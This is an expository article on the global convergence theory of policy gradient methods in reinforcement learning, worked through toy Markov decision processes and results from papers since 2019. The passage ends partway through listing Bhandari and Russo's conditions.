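# Policy gradient on a non-concave value function: when it gets stuck and when it provably reaches the optimum

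## Policies, values and the gradient that policy gradient methods follow

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and learns from the rewards that follow. The program's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Policy gradient methods write the policy as a function of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and improve it through many small changes to them. Each change follows the gradient of expected total reward, the vector of partial derivatives that points in the direction where that reward rises fastest. Engineers have used this kind of search to control robots, manage inventory, play arcade games and position ambulances (Bhandari and Russo, 2019, *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*). Most deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, uses algorithms of this family, according to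 Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*.

Gradient ascent reliably reaches the global maximum only if the objective has a suitable shape, such as a concave one. Expected total reward is generally not concave in the policy parameters, so policy gradient methods might end at a poor policy or spend an impractically long time near one. Since 2019, a series of theorems has established when this can and cannot happen. The theorems share a few terms, which a toy problem illustrates.

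### A machine that wears out

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward received t steps from now is weighted by γᵗ.

As an example, suppose a machine is either fresh or worn, and each period its operator either runs it or services it. Running the machine earns 1 if it is fresh and nothing if it is worn, and leaves it worn in both cases. Servicing earns nothing and always leaves the machine fresh. The discount factor γ is 1/2, which is far lower than usual but keeps the arithmetic short.

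A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. An operator who chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin every period has π = 1/2 for each action in every state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total reward from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a and later actions follow the policy. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

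For the coin-tosser the two values solve two linear equations:

V(fresh) = ½ · (1 + ½ V(worn)) + ½ · (½ V(fresh))

V(worn) = ½ · (½ V(worn)) + ½ · (½ V(fresh))

The solution is V(fresh) = 3/4 and V(worn) = 1/4. Running a fresh machine then has value 1 + ½ · ¼ = 1.125, which exceeds V(fresh) by an advantage of 0.375. The best policy runs the machine when it is fresh and services it when it is worn, which gives values of 4/3 and 2/3. This policy is deterministic and optimal from both states, and every finite MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

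The visitation distribution d(s) records where a policy spends its time, with later periods discounted:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(state at time t is s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A coin-tosser who starts with a fresh machine has d(fresh) = 3/4 and d(worn) = 1/4. The visitation distribution depends on the policy and on the start distribution μ, which is the distribution of initial states used to compute the gradient. The method performs gradient ascent on V(μ), the average of V(s) over μ.

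### Two ways to write a policy as numbers

The direct parameterisation uses the action probabilities themselves as parameters. They must stay non-negative and sum to 1 in each state, but a gradient step can violate both constraints. Projected gradient ascent therefore follows each step by moving to the nearest point that satisfies them.

The softmax parameterisation gives each state-action pair an unconstrained number θ(s,a), a logit, and sets

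π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b)

No projection is necessary. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives the fair coin, and a gap of about 4.6 gives probabilities of 99% and 1%. No finite gap gives exactly 100%, so finite logits can produce policies arbitrarily close to the machine's deterministic optimal policy, but not that policy itself.

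Both schemes are tabular, which means that each state-action pair has its own parameter and the scheme can represent or approach every stochastic policy. A restricted policy class leaves some policies out, possibly the best one. Large problems require a restricted class because it is impossible to store a separate number for every board position or every paragraph of text.

### The policy gradient theorem

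In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the formula on which these methods rest. In the normalisation used above it reads

∇V(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

The gradient is a sum over states and actions of the rate at which a parameter change shifts probability towards the action, multiplied by the action's value in that state and weighted by the time the policy spends there. Sutton and colleagues leave their d unnormalised, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) does not appear in their version.

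The policy gradient formula does not contain the derivative of d, even though changing the policy changes which states the process visits. The proof expands ∇V one period at a time. V(s) is the sum of π(a|s)Q(s,a) over actions, so by the product rule ∇V(s) is the sum of ∇π(a|s)Q(s,a) + π(a|s)∇Q(s,a). Q(s,a) is the immediate reward, which does not depend on the parameters, plus γ times the expected value of the next state. So ∇Q(s,a) is γ times the expected ∇V of the next state, which can be expanded in the same way. Repeating this indefinitely leaves one ∇π · Q term for each period t, weighted by γᵗ, and the expected sum of these weights over visits to a state s is d(s)/(1 − γ).

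The absence of that derivative also makes the method practical, because a program can estimate the sum by averaging over the states and actions it encounters, without a model of the transition probabilities. Most of the theory begins with the exact gradient, computed from a known model, because any failure there cannot be due to sampling noise.

For the direct parameterisation each parameter is one probability, and the theorem reduces to

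∂V(μ)/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s,a) / (1 − γ)

For softmax, raising the logit of action a raises π(a|s) at the rate π(a|s)(1 − π(a|s)) and lowers every other π(b|s) at the rate π(a|s)π(b|s). When these rates go into the theorem, the action values combine into Q(s,a) − V(s), and the result is

∂V(μ)/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

Here are both sets of derivatives for the coin-tosser who starts with a fresh machine.

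| State | Action | Q | A | Direct derivative | Softmax derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | run | 1.125 | +0.375 | 1.69 | +0.28 |
| fresh | service | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| worn | run | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| worn | service | 0.375 | +0.125 | 0.19 | +0.03 |

All four direct derivatives are positive because no reward is negative, but the four probabilities cannot all rise at once, since they must sum to 1 in each state. Only differences between the derivatives within a state matter. Moving probability from servicing a fresh machine to running it raises the value at a rate of 1.69 − 0.56, or about 1.13. The softmax derivatives already reflect this constraint and sum to zero in each state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that Q can be replaced by A when the parameterisation itself keeps the probabilities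 summing to 1. The direct parameterisation relies on the projection for this, so Q cannot simply be replaced by A in the direct formula.

The more important difference is the extra factor π(a|s) in the softmax formula. Suppose the operator runs a fresh machine only 1% of the time and services it otherwise, while still choosing either action with equal probability when the machine is worn. This policy earns about 0.02 from a fresh start, against an optimum of 1.33. Running the fresh machine has an advantage of almost 1, and the direct derivative for that action is about 1.99. The softmax derivative is only about 0.02, because the formula shrinks it in proportion to how rarely the policy takes the action. Under softmax, any policy that puts almost all its probability on a single action in each state (a near-deterministic policy) has a gradient close to zero, whether those actions are good or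 bad. This factor causes many of the later difficulties. The natural policy gradient, a rescaled form of the method, removes it.

### Comparing two policies

The gradient describes only what happens after a very small change. An exact identity, the performance difference lemma, compares any two policies π and π′ however far apart they are:

V^π(s₀) − V^π′(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π′(s,a)], with s drawn from d^π and a from π

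The difference in value between the new policy and the old one equals the total advantage, relative to the old policy, of the actions the new policy takes along its own path. Wen Sun's course note *Performance Difference Lemma* credits this result to Kakade and Langford (2002). The note derives it by comparing the two policies for one step, writing the remaining difference as the same problem from the next state, and repeating.

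We can check the lemma on the machine example. The optimal policy runs the machine when it is fresh and services it when it is worn, so the machine alternates between the two states. From a fresh start, the visitation shares are 2/3 for fresh and 1/3 for worn. Under the coin-tosser's values, running the fresh machine has an advantage of 3/8 and servicing the worn one has an advantage of 1/8. The lemma gives 2 · (2/3 · 3/8 + 1/3 · 1/8) = 7/12, which equals the difference between the two policies' values, 4/3 − 3/4.

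In the lemma, the distance to the optimum weights each state by how often the *optimal* policy visits it, while the gradient formula weights it by how often the *current* policy does. If the current policy rarely visits a state that the optimal policy visits often, a large possible improvement there barely affects the gradient. A start distribution μ that covers many states partly protects against this. The distribution mismatch coefficient measures how well it does so, and is the largest ratio, over states, of the optimal policy's visitation to μ. For the machine, the coefficient is 4/3 if μ puts half its weight on each condition and the optimal policy's visitation is still counted from a fresh start. If every episode begins with a fresh machine, the coefficient is infinite because μ gives no weight to the worn state, which the optimal policy visits.

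### What walking uphill guarantees

A function is concave if its graph never falls below the straight line joining any two points on it. A concave function has no lesser peaks, and wherever its gradient is zero, it is at its maximum. The value of a policy is not concave in general under either parameterisation, so its gradient could also be zero at a policy that is not optimal.

A stationary point is a parameter value from which no permitted direction gives a first-order improvement. With unconstrained parameters such as logits, the gradient there is zero. With probabilities as parameters, the gradient can be non-zero if every uphill direction breaks a constraint. A stationary point may be the global maximum, a local optimum that is better than everything near it but worse than something further away, or a saddle point. A saddle point is flat to first order but rises in some directions and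 falls in others, like the middle of a mountain pass or the function xy at the origin. On a plateau, the policy is far from optimal and the gradient is tiny but not zero, so a plateau contains no stationary points.

Without concavity, the usual assumption is smoothness. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Jamieson gives the standard argument for what follows. A step of 1/β times the gradient raises V by at least ‖∇V‖²/(2β), where ‖∇V‖ is the gradient's length. The total rise can never exceed V* − V⁽⁰⁾, the gap between the optimal value and the initial one. So the squared gradient lengths over T steps sum to at most 2β(V* − V⁽⁰⁾), and the smallest of them is at most

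2β(V* − V⁽⁰⁾) / T

The gradient must therefore become small at some point, but the argument doesn't show that the policy is then good. For example, the operator who runs a fresh machine 1% of the time has a softmax gradient of length 0.03 but collects only about 1.5% of the best attainable reward. To show that a small gradient implies a good policy, we need an additional inequality, called gradient domination, which bounds the distance from the optimal value by a measure of the gradient. Much of the theoretical work since 2019 has been about finding which problems satisfy such an inequality.

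### What "stuck" can mean

People say that a policy gradient method "got stuck" in at least three situations, and the remedies differ.

A true local optimum is the most serious obstacle. Every small change to the parameters makes the policy worse, so neither more iterations nor a more accurate gradient helps. Bhandari and Russo construct an example with two states and one parameter that has such an optimum even though the policy class contains the optimal policy.

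With softmax policies, the method can approach some policies only as its parameters go to infinity. Bhandari and Russo observe that, outside degenerate cases, the softmax objective has no stationary points. In the machine problem, running a fresh machine has a positive advantage under every policy with finite logits, so the gradient never vanishes. It tends to zero as the logits grow, whether the policy approaches the optimal deterministic policy or a bad one. The endless growth of the logits is harmless if the limit is the optimum, but the shrinking gradient is not enough to determine whether ascent could drift towards a bad limit instead. A proof therefore has to follow the whole path of the parameters.

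The method can also spend a very long time on a plateau before leaving it. Let p be the small probability with which the operator runs a fresh machine. The softmax derivative for that action is about 2p, so a step of size η raises p by only about 4ηp². The time needed to leave the plateau is therefore roughly proportional to 1/p. Starting at one in a million takes thousands of times longer than starting at one in a hundred, even with exact gradients and no local optima. A proof of convergence in the limit does not rule out such a delay, and with a finite computing budget, a long enough plateau looks the same as a local optimum.

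### What was known before 2019

The convergence theorem of Sutton and colleagues shows that the gradient tends to zero. This is weaker than the convergence to a "locally optimal policy" that they announced, because the gradient is also zero at a saddle point. Textbooks and surveys repeated one claim or the other. Agarwal and colleagues call convergence to a stationary point the "folklore" guarantee, and Bhandari and Russo found almost nothing in the literature about how good those stationary points were. Kunnumkal and Topaloglu had proved global convergence for an inventory problem in 2008, and Fazel and colleagues did so for a classical problem in linear control in 2018, but each proof relied on special features of its problem. For an ordinary finite MDP, which dynamic programming solves routinely, it remained unclear whether plain gradient ascent would find the best policy or how long it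 would take.

Two groups studied this question, and each describes the other's paper as concurrent work. Agarwal and colleagues analyse particular algorithms, mostly in the tabular case, and count the steps they need. Bhandari and Russo study the shape of the objective and look for structural conditions under which every stationary point is optimal. Some of these conditions hold for restricted policy classes. Bhandari and Russo minimise costs, while Agarwal and colleagues maximise rewards, so a bad local minimum in Bhandari and Russo's paper corresponds to a bad local maximum in the other. Bhandari and Russo also multiply the total cost by 1 − γ, which turns it into a per-period average and cancels the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the gradient.

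## A two-decision problem: the value is not concave, yet every stationary point can be optimal

Two decisions in a row are enough to make the value of a policy non-concave. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with a small MDP in which an episode begins at one decision, the right choice leads to another decision, and the right choice there earns a reward r. A wrong choice at either point ends the episode with nothing. If the policy chooses rightly with probability p at the first decision and q at the second, its value from the start is

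V = pqr

Discounting would only multiply this by a constant, so we leave it out, which amounts to taking γ very close to 1. The proof compares three policies.

| Policy | p | q | Logit gap at each decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 3/4 | 3/4 | log 3 | 9r/16 |
| Mostly wrong | 1/4 | 1/4 | −log 3 | r/16 |
| Halfway between | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4r/16 |

The average of the first two values is 5r/16. A concave function would be at least that high at the midpoint, but the value there is only 4r/16.

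The same numbers work for both parameterisations. With the direct one, the midpoint of 3/4 and 1/4 is 1/2. With softmax, logits of log 3 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one give the right action probability 3/4. Reversing the sign of every logit gives it probability 1/4, and the midpoint of the two sets of logits is zero, which gives probability 1/2. The two midpoints agree only because the example is symmetric. Halfway between logit gaps of 0 and 4.6, for instance, the probability is 91%, while halfway between the corresponding probabilities of 50% and 99% it is 74.5%. So a function can be concave in the probabilities without being concave in the logits. Even with only one decision, where the value is linear in the probabilities, it can be non-concave in the logits.

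The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the value curves. Neither p nor q appears squared in pqr, so the diagonal entries are zero, and both off-diagonal entries equal r. Its eigenvalues are +r and −r at every point, so the value is not concave, since a concave function's Hessian has no positive eigenvalues. The value curves upwards when p and q rise together (at p = q = t it is rt²), because getting better at one decision is worth more if the policy is already good at the other. It curves downwards when one rises as the other falls.

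### The corner where no single change helps

The gradient of pqr with respect to p and q is (qr, pr). At p = q = 1 it points out of the permitted square, so this point is stationary, and it is also optimal. The only other stationary point is p = q = 0, where both derivatives are zero because improving one decision has no effect while the other is always wrong. This policy earns nothing, the worst possible result.

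The gradient is zero only when both probabilities are zero. Agarwal and colleagues argue informally that a policy which never visits a rewarding state has a zero gradient, but this is slightly too broad for the direct parameterisation. With p = 0 and q = 1/2, the policy never reaches the second decision, yet the derivative with respect to p is r/2, because the exact gradient includes the values of actions that the policy never takes.

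Gradient ascent also has to start exactly at the corner to stay there. If p and q start at the same small number and the step size is η, each step multiplies both by 1 + ηr. With ηr = 0.1, they take about 73 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1, and about 145 from 0.000001. This delay is mild with two decisions but severe with a long chain of them.

Now suppose that half of the episodes begin at the second decision. The objective becomes

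V(μ) = ½pqr + ½qr

and its derivatives are ½qr with respect to p and ½pr + ½r with respect to q. The derivative with respect to q is at least r/2 everywhere, so the method improves the second decision even if the policy always gets the first one wrong. Once q is positive, the derivative with respect to p is positive too. The only stationary point left is p = q = 1. The same is true if any positive share of episodes, short of all of them, begins at the second decision.

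The objective is still not concave, since its Hessian has eigenvalues +r/2 and −r/2. Concavity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for gradient ascent to find the optimum here.

### Gradient domination

This result extends to every finite MDP with the direct parameterisation. Let ρ be the start distribution on which we judge a policy. It can differ from μ, which determines the gradient. The gradient domination lemma of Agarwal and colleagues states that for every policy π

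V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ maxₛ [d*(s)/d(s)] · max_π̄ (π̄ − π) · ∇V^π(μ)

Here d* is the visitation distribution of an optimal policy started from ρ, and d is that of the current policy π started from μ. The last factor is the largest first-order gain available, meaning the most that V(μ) would rise in moving from π to any policy π̄ if the gradient stayed constant. This gain is zero at a stationary point, so if the ratio of visitations is finite, the distance to the optimal value is also zero.

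The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, applied to an optimal policy π* and the current one:

V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d*(s) Σₐ π*(a|s) A^π(s,a)

The average advantage of the optimal policy's actions in a state cannot exceed the largest advantage there. The right-hand side is therefore at most

1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d*(s) maxₐ A^π(s,a)

This sum weights states by d*, but the gradient weights them by d. To switch to d, we write d*(s) as d*(s)/d(s) times d(s) and replace the ratio with its largest value over all states. The advantages in a state average to zero under π, so the largest of them is at least zero. No term in the sum is therefore negative, and replacing the ratio cannot decrease the sum.

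The remaining sum, 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) maxₐ A^π(s,a), turns out to be the first-order gain. Let π̄ be the policy that takes the action with the largest advantage in every state. Then maxₐ A^π(s,a) equals Σₐ π̄(a|s) A^π(s,a). Subtracting Σₐ π(a|s) A^π(s,a) makes no difference, because that sum is zero. Replacing A with Q makes no difference either, because the two differ by V(s), which is the same for every action, and the differences π̄(a|s) − π(a|s) sum to zero. This leaves

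Σₛ d(s)/(1 − γ) · Σₐ (π̄(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q^π(s,a)

By the policy gradient theorem for the direct parameterisation, this is (π̄ − π) · ∇V^π(μ), which completes the proof.

The ratio d*(s)/d(s) is awkward to use because d changes with every step. However, the first period alone contributes (1 − γ)μ(s) to d(s), so d(s) is never smaller than that. This gives a second form of the lemma:

V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ D/(1 − γ) · max_π̄ (π̄ − π) · ∇V^π(μ), where D = maxₛ d*(s)/μ(s)

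D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. If μ gives every state positive probability, D is finite and every stationary point is optimal. Each stationary point is optimal from any starting state, because the inequality holds for every ρ.

We can check both forms on the machine that wears out. Suppose the gradient uses fresh and worn starts equally often, and we judge the policy from a fresh start. The coin-tosser spends half its time in each state. The largest advantages are 3/8 and 1/8, so the first-order gain is 2 · (½ · 3/8 + ½ · 1/8) = 1/2. Its visitation distribution equals μ, so the largest ratio is the mismatch coefficient of 4/3 found earlier. The first form therefore bounds the distance to the optimum by 1/2 · 4/3 = 2/3, and the true distance is 7/12. The second form has the extra factor 1/(1 − γ) = 2 and gives 4/3, a valid but much looser bound.

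Agarwal and colleagues trace the argument to Kakade and Langford, who used it in 2002 to analyse conservative policy iteration, which improves a policy in small increments. Scherrer and Geist published a variant of the lemma in 2014. Agarwal and colleagues recast it as a gradient domination property, similar to one Polyak studied in 1963, so that general results on non-concave optimisation would apply. Bhandari and Russo reach the same conclusion about stationary points from a more general theorem.

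### What the mismatch coefficient measures

In the two-decision problem, if every episode begins at the first decision, an optimal policy always reaches the second one and the current policy reaches it with probability p, so the ratio of visitations there is 1/p. At p = q = 0.01, the first-order gain is about 0.02r, while the policy falls short of the optimum by almost r. Multiplying the gain by 1/p = 100 gives about 2r, which is more than the shortfall. At p = 0 the ratio is infinite, so the lemma gives no information and does not rule out the bad stationary point. When half of the episodes begin at the second decision, the ratio is never more than 2. Terminal states do not matter because they involve no decision.

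D can be large in bigger problems. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) notes that D is at most the number of states |S| if μ is uniform. D equals 1 if μ and ρ are both the long-run state distribution of an optimal policy. Choosing that distribution requires knowing an optimal policy, and the distribution may give some states zero probability.

The coefficient thus reflects how hard the problem is to explore. A good μ starts the learner in the states that matter, so it doesn't have to discover how to reach them. This is feasible in a simulator that can begin an episode in any state, but much harder for a physical robot or any other system that always starts in the same state. We usually can't calculate D in advance, because it depends on how often the optimal policy visits each state.

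### Projected gradient ascent

Gradient domination describes the shape of the objective. To turn it into a running time we need an algorithm, and the simplest is projected gradient ascent:

π_new = Proj(π + η∇V^π(μ))

In each state, the projection subtracts the same constant from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the constant so that the entries sum to 1. For example, if a gradient step turns the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, the projection subtracts 0.05 from each and returns 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Unlike softmax, the projection can set the probability of a bad action to exactly zero.

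For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of η = (1 − γ)³/(2γ|A|), where |A| is the number of actions, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best policy found in T steps is within ε of the optimal value whenever

T > 64γ|S||A| D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

This is their Theorem 4.1, and its proof combines the lemma with the standard analysis of gradient ascent. The value is β-smooth with β = 2γ|A|/(1 − γ)³, and the step size is η = 1/β. Because of the constraints, the gradient is measured by the length of the move after projection, divided by η. By the usual summing argument, the smallest value of this measure over T steps is at most the square root of 2β(V* − V⁽⁰⁾)/T, where V* − V⁽⁰⁾ is the initial distance to the optimum under μ.

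If that length is small, the first-order gain per unit of distance is at most twice as large in any permitted direction from the new policy. Any two policies are at most 2√|S| apart, which bounds the gain of moving all the way to any other policy. Inserting this into the second form of the lemma gives a distance to the optimum of at most

4√|S| · D/(1 − γ) · √(2β(V* − V⁽⁰⁾)/T)

Setting this equal to ε and solving for T gives the theorem. Of the six powers of 1/(1 − γ), three come from smoothness, two from the squared factor in the lemma, and one from the initial distance, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

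The bound is polynomial in every quantity, which was new for plain gradient ascent on a general finite MDP, but it is large even for small problems. For the two-state machine with γ = 1/2, D = 4/3 and ε = 0.1, it is about 1.5 million steps. Raising γ to 0.99, a more typical discount factor, increases it to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶. For a general problem with uniform μ, the bound can grow with the cube of the number of states, since D² may be as large as |S|².

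On an easy problem, the method can be much faster than the theorem's worst-case constants suggest. For the machine with equal numbers of fresh and worn starts and γ = 1/2, the theorem's step size is 1/16. Working through the updates by hand shows that projected gradient ascent, started at the coin-tossing policy, reaches the optimal policy exactly in fewer than 50 steps.

The guarantee also applies to the best policy found during training, not necessarily the last one. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, because a learner that samples behaviour from each policy can use those samples to estimate that policy's value.

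### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Under Theorem 4.1, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. Two later papers reduced this to ten times as many.

*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) derives the faster rate from a property called hidden convexity. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Total reward and the constraints are both linear in these numbers. The problem is non-concave only because the action probabilities are a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure.

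In the two-decision problem, the new coordinates are u = p, the expected number of right choices at the first decision, and v = pq, the expected number at the second. The value is rv, which is linear in these coordinates, and the permitted points form the triangle 0 ≤ v ≤ u ≤ 1, so every local maximum on the triangle is global.

These coordinates also explain the bad corner. If every episode begins at the first decision, all policies with p = 0 correspond to the single point u = v = 0, whatever their q. Moving from there towards the optimum means increasing u and v equally, which requires q = 1. A policy with q = 0 would have to change q from 0 to 1 to follow that line, so it cannot do so through a small change in its probabilities. When some episodes begin at the second decision, the policy visits it whatever p is. The occupancy measure then determines q, and small changes in the occupancy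 measure correspond to small changes in p and q, and vice versa.

The result of Zhang and colleagues covers any objective that is a concave function of the occupancy measure, including some that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible. For ordinary total reward, it improves the error after t steps from order 1/√t to order 1/t.

Xiao reached the same rate by a different route that stays with the action probabilities. The number of steps becomes of order

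|S||A| D² / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε)

The gain comes from using gradient domination at every step. Agarwal and colleagues apply it once, at the end, to the smallest gradient of the run. But the inequality also implies that the gradient is large while the policy is far from optimal, so early steps make fast progress. If g is the current distance to the optimum, a step reduces it by at least a constant times the square of the new distance. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out this recursion in a short proof of Xiao's general theorem. Halving the distance from g then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/g. Each halving takes up to twice as many steps as the one before, so the total, like the last halving, is proportional to 1/ε. The initial distance no longer appears as a factor, which accounts for the missing power of 1/(1 − γ).

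### Larger steps and exact optimality

These proofs all require a small step size, since smoothness only controls the objective near the current policy. The restriction is odd, because with very large steps the algorithm becomes policy iteration, a classical dynamic programming algorithm known to converge quickly. As η grows, the projection puts all the probability on the actions with the highest Q in each state.

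Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes*, removed the restriction. They use the explicit form of the projection to show that in every state the new policy's average advantage over the old one is at least

M² / (M + (2 + 5|A|)/ηₛ)

where M is the largest advantage in that state and ηₛ = η d(s)/(1 − γ) is the effective step size there. Policy iteration would achieve the full M. The performance difference lemma then converts these improvements into an increase in value. The error after k steps is of order 1/k for any constant η, provided that μ gives every state positive probability. The bound gets better as η grows, so the small step size required by the earlier proofs is far from the best choice.

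Liu and colleagues also prove that the algorithm reaches an exactly optimal policy in finitely many steps. Taking a single non-optimal action and acting optimally afterwards loses at least Δ, the smallest such loss. Once the policy is close enough to optimal, its advantage estimates are all accurate enough to separate optimal actions from non-optimal ones by a clear margin. The next step then lowers the probabilities of the non-optimal actions so far that the projection sets them to zero.

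For the machine, Δ is 1/3, the loss from running it when it is worn. With equal numbers of fresh and worn starts, their formula guarantees exact optimality within about 1.8 million steps at a step size of 1/16, and within 120 steps at a step size of 24. From the coin-tossing policy, a single step of size 24 reaches the optimum, because the best action in each state under that policy's values is already the optimal one.

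Liu, Li and Wei (2024), in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove linear (geometric) convergence for any constant step size, meaning that the distance to the optimum shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. The proof builds on finite termination. If the algorithm is more than one step from finishing, the distance to the optimum must exceed a certain threshold. Above that threshold, an improvement proportional to the square of the distance is also at least a fixed proportion of the distance itself.

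The geometric rate can still be slow, because the proportion can be tiny. For the machine, the theorem guarantees that the distance halves about every 1.2 million steps with a step size of 1/16, and about every 43 steps with a step size of 24. The proportion also depends on Δ, as does the bound on the number of steps to exact optimality. If two actions are almost equally good, Δ is close to zero and both guarantees become weak, even though choosing the worse action loses very little value. The 1/k bound doesn't involve Δ, so it is more informative for such problems when an approximately optimal policy is good enough.

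*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends the analysis to problems without discounting, where the factor 1/(1 − γ) would be infinite. It proves that projected policy gradient finds a policy within ε of the optimum if it projects onto a smaller set of policies that depends on ε. The rate is slower than geometric, and for a fixed set the theorem does not guarantee convergence to the exact optimum.

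The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) points out that projection also adds computation to every step and fits poorly with function approximation, where a model with fewer parameters replaces the table of probabilities. The proof of gradient domination relies on the table too, because it compares the current policy with one that switches to the best action independently in each state. When several states share a parameter, the model may be unable to represent that policy.

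## One parameter shared by two states: a real local optimum, and the condition that rules it out

Bhandari and Russo use a problem with two states to show how much harm a shared parameter can do. An agent is on the left or on the right, and in each period it chooses where to be next. Staying left costs 1, staying right costs nothing, and switching sides costs 2. If the discount factor γ is above 1/2, the best policy goes right from both states, because switching once costs less than the 1/(1 − γ) cost of staying left forever. We can therefore restrict the search to policies that go right with the same probability θ in both states and still include the optimal policy, at θ = 1.

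### The cost curve

Let γ = 0.9, and let each episode begin in either state with probability 1/2. The objective ℓ(θ) is the discounted cost per period (the total discounted cost times 1 − γ), so we now use gradient descent.

From the left state, one period costs (1 − θ) · 1 + θ · 2 = 1 + θ on average. From the right state it costs 2(1 − θ). In the first period the two states are equally likely, and the expected cost is 1.5 − 0.5θ. In every later period the agent is on the right with probability θ, because it went right with that probability the period before. The expected cost is then

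(1 − θ)(1 + θ) + θ · 2(1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ − 3θ²

The first period has weight 0.1 and all later periods together have weight 0.9, so

ℓ(θ) = 0.1 (1.5 − 0.5θ) + 0.9 (1 + 2θ − 3θ²) = 1.05 + 1.75θ − 2.7θ²

The two ends of the curve are easy to check. At θ = 1, half of the episodes yield a reward of 2, only in the first period, so the value is 0.1 · ½ · 2 = 0.10. At θ = 0, an episode that begins on the left yields 1 in every period, an average of 1. One that begins on the right yields 2 and then 1 forever, an average of 1.1. The value is the mean of these two averages, 1.05.

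Between these ends the cost rises to a peak of 1.33 at θ = 1.75/5.4, or about 0.32, and then falls. Gradient descent from any θ above the peak, including the coin-tosser's 0.5, reaches the optimal policy. From any θ below the peak, it moves to θ = 0 and stays there, where the cost is more than ten times the optimal cost. The policy at θ = 0 is a true local optimum, because the slope there is +1.75 and no policy has a cost below its 1.05 until θ exceeds about 0.65.

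A better start distribution doesn't help here, although it removed the bad corner in the two-decision problem. If a share w of the episodes begins on the right, the slope at θ = 0 is 0.1(1 − 3w) + 1.8, which is between 1.6 and 1.9 for every w.

Nor does a logit. Writing θ = 1/(1 + e^−x), with x unconstrained, gives

dℓ/dx = θ(1 − θ)(1.75 − 5.4θ)

The new factor θ(1 − θ) is positive, so descent still moves away from the peak on both sides. The peak, at x ≈ −0.74, is the only finite stationary point and has the highest cost of any policy in the class. If x starts below this value, it decreases without bound and the cost approaches 1.05. After a large number k of steps of small size η, θ is roughly 1/(1.75ηk), and the gradient shrinks with it. This suboptimal limit is now at x = −∞, so a search for local minima among finite logits would miss it.

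### Two states that need different changes

The action values, which here are costs, show the problem at θ = 0. This table describes the policy that always goes left.

| Current state | Share of time there | Q for going left | Q for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.95 | 10 | 11.9 |
| Right | 0.05 | 11 | 9.9 |

Each entry counts the cost of one action followed by always going left. Going right from the left state is a mistake because the agent incurs a cost of 2 to get there and 2 to come back. In the right state, staying for one more period is better than leaving immediately because it postpones the cost of moving. The shared parameter changes both choices at once, and the derivative of the cost with respect to it is 0.95 · 1.9 − 0.05 · 1.1 = 1.75. The derivative is positive because the loss in the left state is larger than the gain in the right state, and the policy visits the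 left state more often.

With a separate parameter for each state, descent would first raise the probability of staying in the right state. Once that probability passed about 0.70, moving there from the left state would lower the objective, so descent would also raise the probability of that move. A downhill path therefore leads from the bad policy to the optimal one, but it passes through policies that treat the two states differently, which the restricted class excludes.

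### The one-period problem

Policy iteration takes such a path in large steps, each time switching in every state to the action that is cheapest under the Q of the current policy π. Bhandari and Russo describe the switch as the minimisation of a one-period objective, which they also call the Bellman objective:

B(π̄) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π̄(a|s) Q(s,a)

Both d and Q are defined by the current policy π and stay fixed as π̄ varies. B(π̄) is the expected cost of following π̄ for one period and π from then on, averaged over the states π visits, weighted by d.

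Gradient descent on ℓ is closely related to this problem, because ℓ and B have the same gradient at π̄ = π. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which expresses ℓ(π̄) − ℓ(π) as the one-period cost of π̄ minus that of π, with both weighted by the states that π̄ visits. Changing π̄ also changes the weights, but they multiply a difference that is zero at π̄ = π, so to first order only the change in actions matters. In the example at θ = 0, the one-period objective is B(θ̄) = 10.05 + 1.75θ̄, and its slope of 1.75 equals the slope of ℓ at θ = 0.

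The main results of Bhandari and Russo rest on two conditions:

- **Closure under policy improvement.** For every policy π in the class, some policy in the class takes a cheapest action, according to the Q of π, in every state at once.
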